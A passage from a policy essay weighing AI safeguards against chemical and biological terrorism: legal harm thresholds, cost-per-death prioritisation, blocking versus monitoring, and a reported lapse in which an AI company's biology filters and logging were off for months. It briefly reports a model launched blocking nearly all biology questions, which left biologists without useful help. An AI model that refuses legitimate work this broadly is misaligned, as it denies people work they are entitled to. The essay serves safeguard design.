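| Definition | Attack like Tokyo | 100 attacks with five deaths each |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably not | Not on deaths alone |
| xAI | No | Yes, if deaths from separate attacks add up |
| California and amended RAISE Act | Almost certainly | Probably not |
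| Original RAISE Act | Very likely | Yes, if harm from separate attacks adds up |
| Anthropic, for compliance | No | No |

The alternative thresholds based on damage are unlikely to change these results. California counts property damage or loss, and a toxic gas can close a subway for days without damaging much property.

Under the California definition, the series of attacks probably falls outside the threshold because each one is a separate incident. One of them could still qualify if it killed five people and seriously injured at least 46 others. Attacks in the historical record injured 14.5 people for each death, so an attack that killed five would injure about 73. Nearly two thirds of those injuries would have to be serious for the attack to qualify.

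New York's amended threshold therefore covers an attack that kills or seriously injures 60 people, which the original did not. But it no longer clearly covers a series of small attacks, however many people they kill in total.

Without a single-incident requirement, a product with a billion users might pass the threshold through unrelated harms spread over many years, and developers would struggle to tell which risks the law covered. Legislators who wanted to include series of attacks could instead add up deaths within one year from the same kind of help by the same model.

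The term "single incident" is also somewhat ambiguous. If one group used instructions from one conversation in all 100 attacks, a prosecutor might argue that the model's help and everything that followed were one incident. That argument would be much harder to make about 100 strangers who each had their own conversation, and detection also works least well against them.

The injury clause matters most for chemical weapons. Gupta and colleagues count about one chemical event with at least 100 casualties every three years, and a threshold that includes serious injuries can cover attacks of this kind. A threshold of thousands of deaths would exclude every chemical attack in the terrorism record.

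### The case for weighing probability more

Ryan Brobst, a military analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argued in September 2026 that AI companies focus too much on the worst threats and too little on the most likely ones. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, he points out that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. He wants companies to give conventional weapons about as much attention as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to consider a threat's probability as well as its magnitude.

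Brobst mainly argues that attacks often fail because of incompetence and poor logistics, and that AI can help attackers overcome both. He attributes most of the difference in deaths between the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people, and the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, to knowledge, planning and logistics. He also mentions a 2025 bombing in Las Vegas, which police described as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

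A rough calculation supports part of his case. If conventional attacks kill 5,000 people a year, AI would have to raise that toll by only 0.4% to add 19 deaths, as many as recorded chemical attacks cause in an average year. A 2.7% increase would match the 133 deaths that AI adds when it doubles the number of chemical attacks, their success rate and the deaths per successful attack. But the conventional toll would have to more than triple to match the 12,000 deaths a year that AI adds to epidemics in Righetti's main scenario.

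Brobst gives no estimate of how much AI increases the danger, and his examples mostly show that attackers used AI, not that they needed it. The Oklahoma City bombers learned from military training, printed manuals and a novel. Their case shows that information can make an attack deadlier, but also that a determined attacker could find such information without AI.

His argument, applied to chemicals, supports paying more attention to common, crude attacks. Most recorded chemical attacks used acids, tear gas and other substances simpler than nerve agents. A company that follows the argument would test whether its models help with ordinary poisons, as well as with the weapons that might kill 3,000 people. But the crudest attacks need so little skill that AI may hardly improve them, so the best targets for testing are probably attacks that people often attempt and often fail to carry out.

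If giving probability more weight moves chemical weapons up the list, it moves bombs and guns up further. Brobst himself notes that explosives have often been deadlier than the worst chemical terrorist attack. Putting chemical safeguards before conventional ones therefore requires another reason, such as evidence that AI helps more with chemical weapons than with conventional ones.

### Acting before the first case

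Defenders of the focus on pandemics reply that society can learn from frequent, small attacks, but that a deliberate epidemic would be too harmful a way to learn. If there were 14 chemical attacks a year, people might discover a weakness in an AI company's filters within months, after tens of deaths. But even in Righetti's AI scenario, a company could rely on a useless biological filter for ten years and probably see nothing wrong. The first sign of failure could be an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people.

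Stelling and colleagues describe the same problem for AI safety in general. Older high-risk industries improved their practices by learning from accidents, but that approach fails if the first accident is global or irreversible. Companies therefore have to identify such risks and prepare responses in advance.

Another reason for caution is that a company can relax an overly strict safeguard with an update, but nobody can recall a contagious virus. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. This made the model nearly useless for biologists at first.

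This is a strong reason to protect against epidemics early, but it has limits. Every death is irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not separate the two risks. The important difference is how many people could die before anyone can respond. The argument also holds only if the disaster has a credible probability. Otherwise, it would justify unlimited spending on any imaginable disaster.

Nor does putting epidemics first mean that every later safeguard has to be biological.

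### Which safeguard should come next

A developer with limited money should compare what each additional safeguard would achieve:

Value of a safeguard = expected deaths it prevents per year ÷ its yearly cost

This example uses invented costs and percentages. Each safeguard costs $10 million a year, including the cost of refusing legitimate questions. The first biological safeguard prevents half of the deaths that AI adds, the second prevents a quarter of what remains, and the third prevents 1% of what remains after that. The first chemical safeguard prevents half of the 133 deaths a year that AI adds to chemical attacks. The table shows the deaths prevented each year under two estimates of the epidemic deaths that AI adds annually, 12,000 from Righetti's scenario and 360 from the central result of the 2026 laboratory trial.

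| Safeguard | If AI adds 12,000 epidemic deaths | If AI adds 360 epidemic deaths |
|---|---|---|
| First biological | 6,000 | 180 |
| Second biological | 1,500 | 45 |
| Third biological | 45 | 1 |
| First chemical | 67 | 67 |

Under Righetti's estimate, the developer should build two biological safeguards and then a chemical one. After the first two, AI would still add 4,500 epidemic deaths a year, 34 times as many as it would add through chemical attacks. But a chemical safeguard would then prevent 67 deaths, compared with only 45 for a third biological one. Under the estimate from the trial, the chemical safeguard should come second.

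The result depends on how quickly the benefit of each additional biological safeguard shrinks. With Righetti's estimate, the third biological safeguard is a better choice than the chemical one if it can prevent more than 1.5% of the remaining deaths. If AI adds 50,000 epidemic deaths a year, as the rough conversion of Righetti's medians to means suggests, that threshold falls to about 0.4%. A company that still has serious gaps in its biological safeguards should close those first, but one whose specialists are making tiny improvements to an already strong filter should probably move some of those specialists to chemistry.

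A common rule of risk management, to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm, gives a different answer. Saeri and colleagues attribute this advice to ISO 31000, an international standard. With 12,000 added deaths from biological attacks and 133 from chemical attacks, chemical safeguards would get about 1.1% of the $30 million budget. That is about $330,000, far too little for the $10 million safeguard. Proportional spending is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows how well each safeguard works, but it ignores the possibility that the first few million dollars spent on a neglected risk would do more good than the next few million spent on a larger one.

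### Blocking and monitoring

To guard against chemical attacks, an AI company can answer most questions, monitor for signs of an attack, and then ban users or alert the police. This may be less burdensome than a filter that refuses questions, because it spares most legitimate users, such as students and chemists. But a filter stops attackers before they learn anything, while monitoring works only if someone notices the danger and acts in time.

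Suppose blocking prevents 80% of the harm that AI adds, and monitoring prevents 50%. Blocking would then save about 40 more lives a year than monitoring for chemical attacks, and about 3,600 more for epidemics. If blocking inconveniences a similar number of researchers in both fields, each refused question would, on average, save about 90 times as many lives in biology as in chemistry. A reasonable policy is therefore to block broadly in biology but, in chemistry, to block only requests with no legitimate purpose and monitor the rest. Anthropic's safeguards in April 2026 followed roughly this pattern.

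Monitoring also suits frequent attacks because the company gets practice. If there were 14 attempts a year and monitoring caught half, investigators could use seven cases a year to improve the monitoring. Epidemic attacks would provide little practice, since Righetti's AI scenario has only about one attempt every 18 years.

It could also address the weakest part of Anthropic's detection argument. The police may see no connection between 100 separate attackers until they strike, but the attackers might all ask the same company's chatbot for help beforehand. Brobst recommends that companies work with law enforcement to identify accounts used for illicit activities, even if no single conversation breaks the rules. The difficulty is deciding which cases to report. OpenAI, for example, banned the users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons but did not notify the authorities.

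Monitoring can fail without anyone noticing. In February, Anthropic reported that it had given less priority to offline monitoring, which checks conversations after they happen and can reveal ways around its filters, because the results were not actionable enough. The Next Web reports a more serious lapse, in which Anthropic's biological filters did not run for 11 months, until April 2026, on conversations with about 50,000 people helping to improve its models, mostly outside contractors. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of suspicious requests.

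Anthropic later used an AI model to search the 133 million exchanges. The search marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", partly because there might be other gaps it did not know about.

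A search this late could still identify someone planning another chemical attack, but an epidemic might have started long before it. The search also covered only harmful biological content, so it could not detect requests for help with chemical weapons.
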